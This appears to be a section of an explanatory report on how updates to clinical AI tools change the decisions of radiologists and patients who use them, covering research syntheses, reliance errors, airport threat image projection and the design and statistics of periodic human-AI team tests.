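Suppose a hospital records the AI's answer, the radiologist's final answer and the truth for each X-ray. The team's right answers are those the AI also got right, plus the AI errors she corrected. The AI's right answers are those the team also got right, plus the ones she spoiled by overruling them. The cases that both got right appear in both totals, so they cancel out when the hospital subtracts one total from the other:

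team's right answers − AI's right answers = AI errors corrected − right AI answers spoiled

In the earlier example, the radiologist read 200 X-rays with an AI that was right on 160. She corrected 15 of its errors and changed 9 of its right answers to wrong ones, so the team got 160 + 15 − 9 = 166 right. Suppose the supplier then updates the AI and the hospital repeats the test on 200 new X-rays of similar difficulty. The AI gets 180 right, the radiologist corrects 3 errors and changes 5 right answers to wrong ones, and the team gets 178 right.

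| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 160 (80%) | 180 (90%) |
| AI errors corrected | 15 of 40 | 3 of 20 |
| Right AI answers spoiled | 9 of 160 | 5 of 180 |
| Team right | 166 (83%) | 178 (89%) |
| Gain from human review | +3 points | −1 point |

Testing the model alone would show that accuracy rose from 80% to 90%. Testing people and the model together shows that the accuracy of their final decisions rose only 6 points, from 83% to 89%. Human review went from adding 3 points to subtracting 1, so on the second set the hospital would have done better by accepting every answer from the model.

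This doesn't prove that the radiologist has become careless. If the AI's accuracy is A, and she corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers, then

gain from review = c × (1 − A) − s × A

The gain is positive only while A is below c ÷ (c + s). Before the update, c was 0.375 and s was 0.056, so the break-even accuracy was 87%. If she had kept the same habits with the updated AI, she would have corrected 7 or 8 errors and spoiled about 10 right answers, a slightly bigger loss than the hospital found. An update can therefore make her review harmful even if her habits stay the same.

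It is more worrying that she corrected 15 of the AI's 40 errors before the update but only 3 of 20 after it. She may be checking less, the update may have moved the errors to X-rays she seldom checks, or the remaining errors may be harder to see. The drop could also be due to chance. Even the original gain, from correcting 15 of the AI's answers and spoiling 9, is uncertain. If she had been equally likely to correct or spoil the answer in each of those 24 cases, a split at least that uneven would occur about 31% of the time.

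The hospital can do this calculation without a first answer from the radiologist, which the reliance ratios described earlier require, so it can show her the image and the advice together, as in ordinary work. But to find out whether the AI helps her, the hospital also needs to know how well she does alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), a paper on when a team can beat both of its members, therefore uses seven clinical studies in which clinicians diagnosed each case unaided before they saw any advice.

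### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest early synthesis, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured every difference in standard deviations so that it could combine experiments with different scoring. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

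The effect of combining people and AI depended on which was better at the task. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the two together scored 0.46 higher than people alone in experiments where people outperformed the AI, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone where the AI was better. The break-even formula suggests this is because a better AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones.

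Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and there were signs that the problem might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Teams also tended to do better than either member alone at creating content, and the losses came in decision tasks.

The losses have persisted with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 synthesis. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower (uncertainty range 0.18 to 0.52) than the better of people alone and AI alone.

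The second figure comes from only 171 results, because the other experiments did not test the AI alone. For more than nine-tenths of the results, we therefore can't tell whether people improved on the AI's answers or made them worse. The experiments that did test the AI alone may also be unusual, and their findings varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. The researchers checked samples of the agents' work themselves, but describe these checks as small.

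None of this concerns updates directly. The face recognition experiment described earlier is more relevant to them, because a much better model only slightly raised the share of listed matches that people found.

### When users have to describe the case

The gap can be much larger when the AI knows only what the user tells it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read about one or two medical problems, such as a sudden, severe headache, and imagined having each one at home. They listed the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

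Some participants used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | below 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | below 44.2% |

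People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The conversations show where relevant conditions were missed. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the full description. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user supplied more later. Fewer than 35% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, so in over a third of conversations the chatbot mentioned one but the final answer had none. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%, so they seem to have had little idea which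 suggestions to keep.

Only the loss after the chatbot gave its advice is a failure of reliance in the usual sense. The earlier loss occurred because users left out information or chatbots misread what they wrote. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests skip this earlier stage by starting with a complete case, whereas real patients often start with a vague worry, play it down or describe the wrong problem.

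### Do newer models close the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and today's models are far more capable. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with current models. *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a registered Chinese trial, could help, because it compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine and with the model alone.

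In the nearest large test with real users, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (*SymptomAI*, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots, all using Google's Gemini models. One let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four interviewed the user about the symptoms before giving a final diagnosis. For participants who reported a doctor's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether it was among the AI's top five suggestions. The four interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead.

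Existing chatbots can therefore recover much of the information that users leave out if they ask for it. People also seem to like being asked. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), participants rated a chatbot that sought missing context as more helpful than one that didn't. But Breda and colleagues scored the AI's diagnoses, not what people did after reading them. A newer chatbot could get nearly every diagnosis right and still leave users unsure whether to call an ambulance.

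### Doctors with a capable AI

Doctors can judge medical advice better than the public can, but they too have done worse with an AI than the AI did alone. In the experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues mentioned earlier, AI predictions did not help radiologists on average. According to Bean and colleagues' summary, the 227 radiologists did worse at assessing chest X-rays than the AI alone, whether or not they saw its predictions.

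*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data by turning the radiologists' probabilities into yes-or-no answers for 15 possible findings. Their accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, so they made only about 5% fewer errors. Accuracy was probably high even without the AI because most findings are absent from most X-rays. The main failing seems to have been under-reliance, because Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

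Trials with language models have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes one in which 50 physicians scored no better with a model than with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, by contrast, 70 clinicians improved from 75% with their usual resources to 82% or 85% with an AI that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. The AI alone scored 90%, not significantly different from either team's score. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for 34 students without one.

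A hospital can't predict from a test of the model alone how well its staff will perform with the AI. If the model scores 90%, the team could score well below that, close to it or above it, depending on who uses the AI and how.

### What only a team test can find

An overall score may hide a group of cases in which operators accept nearly everything. A model test can show that an updated AI makes all its errors on elderly patients, but not that the doctor has stopped checking its answers for those patients. The harm can be large. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose accuracy at diagnosis fell by 11.3 percentage points when they had advice from a systematically biased AI. Adding explanations based on the images made no significant difference to this loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues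 in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong. A hospital has to calculate corrections and spoiled answers separately for each patient group to see where this happens in its own work.

Problems that the AI does not flag are even easier to miss, as the students in Skitka's flight experiment showed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists in one American hospital system. When the AI flagged no clot, the radiologists agreed with it 97% of the time.

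A high rate of agreement between radiologists and an AI doesn't show whether the radiologists catch the clots it misses. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite average figures for this kind of AI: it finds 88% of clots and correctly clears 86% of scans that have none. Suppose 150 of 1,000 scans show a clot. The AI then leaves 749 scans unflagged, including 18 with a clot. Radiologists who agree with it on 97% of these will disagree on about 22. Those 22 could include all 18 missed clots, or they could all be false alarms, with every missed clot still unnoticed. The hospital can find out which only by testing with scans whose correct answers are known.

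The same hospital's records also show why even a lot of data from ordinary work can't replace testing people and AI together. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have been deferring to it more. If the hospital had given them scans with known answers each year, it could have seen whether they were accepting more of the right flags, more of the wrong ones, or both.

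Testing the model alone also doesn't measure how well people can still perform when the AI is unavailable. Measuring that requires testing them on cases without AI. Tests of this kind found a drop in detection among Polish colonoscopy doctors but no significant change in Norway.

The interface and the way people work can matter as much as the model. In Breda and colleagues' trial, a test that gave the model a complete written case would not have shown the difference between the chatbots, because there would have been nothing left to ask. Changing the screen or the order of the steps could also change an operator's decisions while the model's answers stay the same, so a supplier that retests only its model would have no reason to expect a problem.

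Finally, averages hide large differences between operators. Even after years of use, some radiologists in the American hospital system rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of the AI's alerts to see details agreed with its flags 91% of the time, compared with 81% both for those who hovered over few alerts and for those who hovered over many. The researchers suggest that those who hovered over few may have been bypassing the AI, while those who hovered over many may have been examining its claims closely. The two groups may therefore need opposite responses, even though they disagreed with the AI equally often.

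Martin found that radiologists gained more from the AI if they were less accurate without it, or if their confidence was closer to their accuracy. A one standard deviation difference in either trait was associated with a 0.5 to 0.7 percentage point difference in benefit, about as large as the average benefit. These are associations, so they don't show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help.

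### What model tests do better

Testing the model alone is much better at finding rare failures than testing people and AI together. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026), a study of whether the way a patient talks affects a model's diagnosis, made 115,200 calls to eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, an average of 14,400 per model. If an AI fails dangerously once in 1,000 cases, a test with 14,400 cases should find about 14 failures, while a team test with 200 cases has only an 18% chance of finding any. A team test with 14,400 X-rays would take a radiologist 480 hours at two minutes each.

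Tests of the model alone also make it easier to compare many versions. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on the same 45 cases, ten times each, and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. Testing 16 versions with people would require either a new group for each version or participants who had already seen the cases. People also learn and get tired during a test, which makes it harder to attribute a small change in results to the model.

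Testing the model alone can expose dangerous advice before anyone can follow it. A hospital should test both the model alone and staff working with it, because the model's errors show which cases to watch when staff use it.

### If the team does worse than the AI, why keep the person?

After the update in the radiologist's example, the AI alone would have got two more X-rays right than the team. If that result held up on more cases and every error mattered equally, her routine review would be hard to justify. The case for removing people will also get stronger as models improve, because fewer operators will be able to correct more errors than they introduce.

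But errors rarely matter equally. Suppose the 3 errors she corrected were missed fractures, each as harmful as 10 false alarms, and the 5 correct answers she changed became false alarms. Her review then prevented as much harm as 30 false alarms would do, and added 5 false alarms. If she had instead corrected 3 false alarms and missed 5 fractures that the AI had found, she would have done much more harm than one would guess from the score.

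The hospital could also change which cases she reviews. If all 3 corrections were on children's X-rays and all 5 spoiled answers were on adults', having her review only the children's would raise the team's score to 183, better than the AI alone. The hospital would have to confirm this on new cases, because a group chosen after seeing the results often looks better than it is. In the 2026 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. They caution that these comparisons don't establish cause, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

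Removing the person also has drawbacks that the test does not measure. If the next update makes the AI worse, nobody will be reading the images closely enough to notice, and a radiologist who has stopped reading them may have lost some of the skill.

The proposal makes little sense for medical chatbots, because the person using them is also the patient. The models scored 94.9% alone only because the researchers gave them a complete description. At home, someone has to notice the symptoms, describe them and decide whether to go to hospital. The low team score is therefore a reason to improve the conversation between the person and the chatbot.

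### Could simulated users replace real ones?

A language model can play the patient or the operator at a fraction of the cost of recruiting people, and it can behave more consistently. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests whether models give in to a patient's mistaken beliefs. It uses the same simulated patient with nine models, so differences between their results are not due to the patient. Simulation works well here because the aim is to compare models under fixed conditions.

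It is hard to predict what real people will do, even with simulated users. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment in 300 conversations with a language model in place of each participant. The simulated users named a relevant medical condition 60.7% of the time, while real users did so less than 34.5% of the time. They chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for real people.

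Simulated users' scores also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult, so researchers cannot correct for the simulated users' better performance by subtracting a fixed amount. When the task was choosing a course of action, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated users scored 10 points higher. When the task was naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. Simulated users also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people given the same scenario often disagreed.

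Exam questions were also a poor substitute for testing people and AI together. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing questions about the same conditions, while people using those models scored below 20%.

These simulations are two years old, and current models may imitate people more convincingly, which researchers could test by comparing them with real users again. But a radiologist's response to an update also depends on what she learned from months of work with the old version, including habits she may not know she has. A language model told to act as an experienced radiologist has never worked with that version, so researchers would have to measure her habits before simulating them, and measure them again whenever they changed.

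## How should a periodic test be designed?

A hospital that wants to know how an AI update changes its radiologists' decisions should test them before the update, soon after it, and again once their habits have settled. It should also repeat the test at fixed intervals between updates, because habits can drift while the model stays the same. Nobody appears to have published a trial of this whole protocol, but airports, airlines and psychologists have tried most of its parts.

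### When to test

The baseline test takes place in the last weeks before the update. Two baseline rounds are better than one because people often do better the second time they take a test. With only one baseline, a hospital could mistake that improvement for a benefit of the update.

The next round should take place in the first days after the update, while radiologists still have their old habits. In the game by Bansal and colleagues, workers recovered with practice after an incompatible update, so a hospital that waited too long could miss the worst period. The later round shows what habits radiologists settle into. No study shows how long that takes, so the hospital might test every month or two until two rounds in a row give similar results. After that, it would test every six months to detect slow drift.

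The hospital can separate the update's effect from everything else that happened that month by giving the new version to a random half of its radiologists first; timing alone isn't enough. Suppose the radiologists with the new version go from following 10% of wrong advice to 20%, while those still on the old version go from 10% to 14%. About 6 points of the rise then come from the update, and the other 4 from something that affected everyone, such as a busy winter.

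### What to put in the test

The hospital needs archived X-rays for which later scans have shown the correct diagnosis. It runs both versions of the AI on these X-rays and sorts the X-rays by the results.

| Cases | What they show |
|---|---|
| Both versions right | Whether radiologists reject good advice |
| Old version right, new version wrong | Whether they follow the update's new errors |
| Old version wrong, new version right | Whether they benefit from its improvements |
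| Seeded cases with a box in the wrong place | Commission errors |
| Seeded cases with a fracture left unmarked | Omission errors |
| Cases read without AI | Unaided skill, and how many fractures radiologists miss anyway |

The versions differ on few cases. In the earlier example of the doctor and her elderly patients, they differed on 70 cases per 1,000, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 14. The hospital should include more than that in the test, then weight the results by how common such cases are among its patients. If doctors follow 80% of the new errors in the test, and the new version makes such errors on 2% of patients, doctors would follow a new error for about 1.6% of patients.

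The wrong advice should come from the AI's real mistakes where possible, since invented mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. One radiologist can see an X-ray with correct advice, another can see the same X-ray with wrong advice, and a third can see it with none. Any difference between their answers that remains after averaging over many X-rays then comes from the advice.

Each round needs new X-rays drawn at random from the same pool, because cases differ so much in difficulty. In the *Looks Fine to Me* programming experiment, the share of people who fixed a hidden defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. If a hospital hand-picked a few different cases for each round, its results could easily change a lot for reasons unrelated to its staff.

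### Threat image projection in airports

Airports already run a similar test, called threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the screen immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. A message also appears if she misses a fictional threat (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005). In the UK, the Department for Transport approves the library of fictional threats, so airports there don't have to build their own.

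The best evidence on how well this works comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed nearly 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The system's target was to add a threat to 2.9% of bags.

They compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so the score is better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch.

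A score based on a few images is an unreliable measure of one person's performance. Buser and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners instead of chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. They recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, reaching 0.8 would have taken 324 images, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer.

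The number rose because average scores had climbed above 90%, which left little room for screeners' scores to differ. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, but the data can't show which. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more, starting with the easiest, when the average score approaches 90%.

A hospital could use the same method, but the results provide little evidence about reliance on AI. The machines in this study had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners had no advice to follow. The airport also had no usable record of false alarms, so a screener who reported a threat in every bag would have had a perfect score. A hospital also has to count how often its staff reject correct advice.

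### Simulator checks for pilots

In many countries, airline pilots are tested in a flight simulator about every six months on emergencies they may never meet in service, such as an engine failure on take-off. The examiner can also safely make the automation fail or have the pilots fly without it. Pilots who perform poorly retrain before they fly passengers again.

Pilots know when they are in a simulator, so the check shows what they can do when they expect trouble, but not how closely they watch the instruments on an uneventful night flight. Threat image projection comes closer to measuring everyday attention, but collecting enough cases takes months. A hospital could use both methods, running a session on archived X-rays around each update and mixing a few seeded cases into routine work between updates.

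### Why a test full of errors flatters people

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In laboratory searches where no more than 10% of images contain a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In breast screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, whereas a typical laboratory search has a target in half of the images, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Mind wandering may be one cause of the effect, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of these misses to it in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

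*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how large the difference can be. Three radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original readers, in routine screening | 61% | 2% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% |

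The radiologists in the study were probably no better than the original readers. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that the list contained many cancers and became more willing to report one. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the two groups were different people and the study group didn't see earlier images or medical histories.

A hospital therefore shouldn't present error rates from such a test as the rates in its ordinary work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* makes this point about its own results, but argues that comparisons between randomised groups in the same test remain valid. They do within the test, but the results may differ in routine practice. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists found a smaller share of the cancers when they used AI. They were unusually suspicious,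 and the AI, whose alarm threshold suited routine screening, drew them back towards routine levels of suspicion. Working alone, the AI flagged 69% of the cancers, compared with 64% for the original readers before they discussed the cases, so in routine screening it might have helped radiologists find more.

Seeded cases can also change how people do the rest of their work. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 users of a medical labelling app judge whether white blood cells were cancerous. Users judged a mix of unlabelled cells and seeded cells with known answers, and received feedback on the seeded ones. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous, but the share of seeded cells that were cancerous was either 20% or 50%. When it was 20%, users missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells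 among the unlabelled ones. When it was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

Airports want this effect because it keeps screeners alert, but it interferes with a hospital's attempt to measure ordinary habits. The problem grows as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong on 10% of X-rays, adding one wrong answer in every 50 cases raises the share of wrong advice to only about 12%. If the AI is wrong on 1%, adding the same number triples the share to about 3%. The hospital should therefore keep the mix of cases the same in every round and, in live work, seed only as many cases as it needs for a statistically reliable result.

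### How many cases the test needs

Suppose radiologists follow wrong advice 10% of the time before an update, and the hospital wants to know if this rises to 20%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of wrong-advice cases it needs in each round is

(1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8))² ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 199

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.15 is the average of the two rates. Detecting smaller changes takes far more cases, such as 686 for a rise from 10% to 15%.

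The formula treats the cases as independent, but some radiologists follow wrong advice more readily than others, so 20 answers from one person contain less information than one answer each from 20 people. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, the hospital has to multiply its number by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

That makes about 577 cases, or 29 radiologists with 20 cases each.

The estimate of 577 cases per round assumes that different radiologists take each round. If the same radiologists take both rounds, much of the variation between radiologists cancels out. In the best case, where everyone's habits shift by the same amount, about 180 cases per round would be enough. Real updates will affect some people more than others, so the number needed is between 180 and 577.

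Testing each person on twenty wrong-advice cases also takes a long time. If the AI is wrong on 10% of the X-rays in a session, a radiologist has to read 200 of them, which takes nearly seven hours at two minutes each. If it is wrong on 25%, she has to read only 80, which takes less than three hours, but she will probably notice that something is odd.

The alternative is to collect the cases during ordinary work. Ten radiologists who each read 40 X-rays a day read 400 in total. If one case in 50 is seeded, they see 8 seeded cases a day and reach 199 in about 25 working days. Testing unmarked fractures as well requires a similar number of separate cases, which would double the time at this rate.

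Ten people are enough only if the same ten take part before and after the update and respond to it similarly. If the hospital wants to use separate groups of ten to draw conclusions about radiologists in general, then at a correlation of 0.1 each group provides at most as much information as 100 independent cases, however long the test runs. For the round just after an update, 25 days is too slow because habits may be changing from week to week, so a concentrated session is better.

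Judging one radiologist takes even longer. At 0.8 seeded cases a day, she would need about six months to see 100 or so, the number of images that gave airport screeners a reliability of 0.7. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger) likewise recommends pooling data before assessing anyone.

### Control charts between rounds

Factories use control charts to notice when a process has changed, and a hospital can do the same with its seeded cases. Each week it plots the share of wrong advice that radiologists followed. It draws a limit three standard deviations above the usual rate, which chance alone will seldom cross. With 40 seeded cases a week and a usual rate of 10%, the limit is

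0.10 + 3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 40) = 24%

The hospital investigates when radiologists follow the wrong advice in 10 or more of the 40 cases. If nothing has changed, this happens by chance about once in four years. But if the true rate of following wrong advice doubles to 20%, the count has only a 27% chance of reaching 10 in any one week, so the hospital takes nearly four weeks on average to detect the change.

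A cumulative chart is better at finding small, lasting changes. The hospital picks a number between the usual 4 cases a week and the 8 it would worry about, say 6. Each week it adds the number of cases above 6 to a running total, or subtracts the number below 6, stopping at zero. If the total starts at zero and the weekly counts are 8, 9, 7 and 9, the total is 2, then 5, 6 and 9. None of those weeks would cross the limit on the first chart, but the total passes a limit of 8 in the fourth week.

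Radiologists who stop believing the AI altogether would look excellent on both charts, so the hospital also needs to chart how often they reject correct advice. It should also rerun the AI on a fixed set of archived X-rays every week. This takes none of the radiologists' time and can reveal an update that the supplier didn't announce.

### What can distort the results

People may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Mixing seeded cases into ordinary work reduces this problem if the cases look ordinary. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one fictional threat image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray were slightly easier to detect. The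 researchers estimate that without these badly aligned images, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the threats instead of 11.7%. People can also recognize an archived X-ray by an old date or a patient with no records.

One seeded case can also affect the next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious error makes people more attentive only briefly. A hospital should space its seeded cases irregularly and, where it safely can, delay feedback until the round is over.

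Test results can change because the mix of patients changes. Suppose radiologists follow 5% of the wrong advice on adults and 25% of it on children. If 20% of the cases with wrong advice involve children, the overall rate is 9%. If a new children's clinic raises that share to 50%, the overall rate becomes 15%, although the radiologists' habits haven't changed. The hospital can avoid this by calculating the rates for adults and children separately and combining them with the same weights every time.

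When a test has no fixed right answer, people's standards may also change. In Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 63 researchers rated six AI-generated research ideas and one idea written by people. Typically about three weeks later, they rated six new AI ideas and, without warning, the same human idea again. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the uncertainty range (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero. Despite its title, the paper offers better evidence that individuals are inconsistent than that they all drift in one direction. The reliability of the repeated ratings was only 0.59, and a person's score had to change by more than 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that their opinion of the idea had changed.

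This matters for anyone who judges an update by asking experts to rate its output. Zhang and colleagues tuned their AI to the first round of ratings, and its ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second. The gain disappeared after they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. A single repeated idea per person is a noisy correction, so the tuning may still have helped a little. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round. A hospital that asks radiologists to rate urgency, for example, should have each of them rate several cases again months later, and give no feedback on those cases, so that the radiologists don't learn the answers.

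### Is it acceptable to plant wrong advice in live work?

The hospital should never attach deliberately wrong advice to the X-ray of a patient who is waiting for a diagnosis. A seeded case has to be an archived image, and the software has to remove the radiologist's report before it reaches anyone's record or sets off treatment. Even with these precautions, seeding one case in 50 adds 2% to the workload, which delays real patients slightly. Radiologists who keep seeing planted errors may also start to reject the AI's good advice.

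A more serious danger is that someone mistakes a real emergency for a test. Buser and colleagues note a related problem at airports, where a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system shows it contains no fictional threat. Radiologists therefore have to treat every image as real until they have signed the report.

Staff should know that seeding happens, but not which cases are seeded. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) told participants in a mock screening task about the seeded images, reasoning that a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. These images all contained targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were about as good as before at telling images with targets from those without. So seeding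 still changes behaviour when people know about it, but with that many seeded cases the change isn't clearly an improvement.

Individual scores need careful handling because a radiologist who has seen 20 seeded cases could look careless through bad luck alone. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results. The hospital should agree with staff beforehand who will see the scores and what consequences they can have.

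Shadow trials and simulated sessions both avoid seeding live work. In a shadow trial, the new version runs on real cases without showing anyone its advice. This exposes nobody to its errors and identifies the cases where it differs from the old version, but it can't show how radiologists would respond. In a simulated session, radiologists see the new version's advice on archived images, so their responses can be observed, and test cases can be much more frequent than in live work. The drawback, as with pilots' checks, is that everyone knows it is a test. For most hospitals, it seems sensible to start with a shadow trial, follow it with simulated sessions, and seed live work only if the sessions leave an important question open.

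### Which result calls for which response?

| Result | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists follow the update's new errors | Habits from the old version | Describe the new errors, or restore the old version |
| They follow more wrong advice although the model is unchanged | Complacency or workload | Check the workload, then try prompts that slow them down |
| They reject more right advice | Distrust, or no experience of the improvements | Show them the AI's record on the hospital's own cases |
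| They miss more unmarked fractures | Less thorough searching | Have them search some images before the AI's marks appear |
| They do worse without AI | Loss of skill | Schedule regular work without it |
| A few people account for most of the errors | Individual habits | Collect more cases, then retrain |

The supplier can also help by training the next version to keep the old one's correct answers, and by stating in its notices where the new version's errors differ from the old one's. The evidence for the hospital's own remedies is uneven.

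Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or making them wait. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites earlier research in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance. In the paper's own experiments, forced pauses did too, but they didn't help people accept good advice they distrusted. Pauses may do little for omission errors. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets, including enforced delays and live feedback on which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at.

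Srinivasan and Thomason mainly tested prompts that adapt to how much a user trusts the AI. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed invented patients, 30 cases each, with a simulated AI. After each case, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

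Those results are promising, but a hospital would struggle to copy the method because its radiologists seldom learn the right answer straight away, and few would rate their trust after every X-ray. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates weren't accurate enough.

Retraining is the standard remedy for low test scores at airports. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and the United States has a similar rule. Evidence that retraining works has to account for luck in the scores. If a score's reliability is 0.7, someone who scores 10 points below average should score only about 7 points below average on the next test, even without training. Feedback on real cases may also help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after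 they had seen their results. But every participant got this feedback, so there was no comparison group without it, and some of the improvement could have come from practice.

The training cases should resemble the errors people are missing. Becker and colleagues had students search for a rare letter T or O, and mixed in extra images that always contained a target. Students got better at finding a letter only if it appeared in the extra images. By the same logic, practice on wrist fractures may not help a radiologist catch the ankle fractures that an updated AI now misses.

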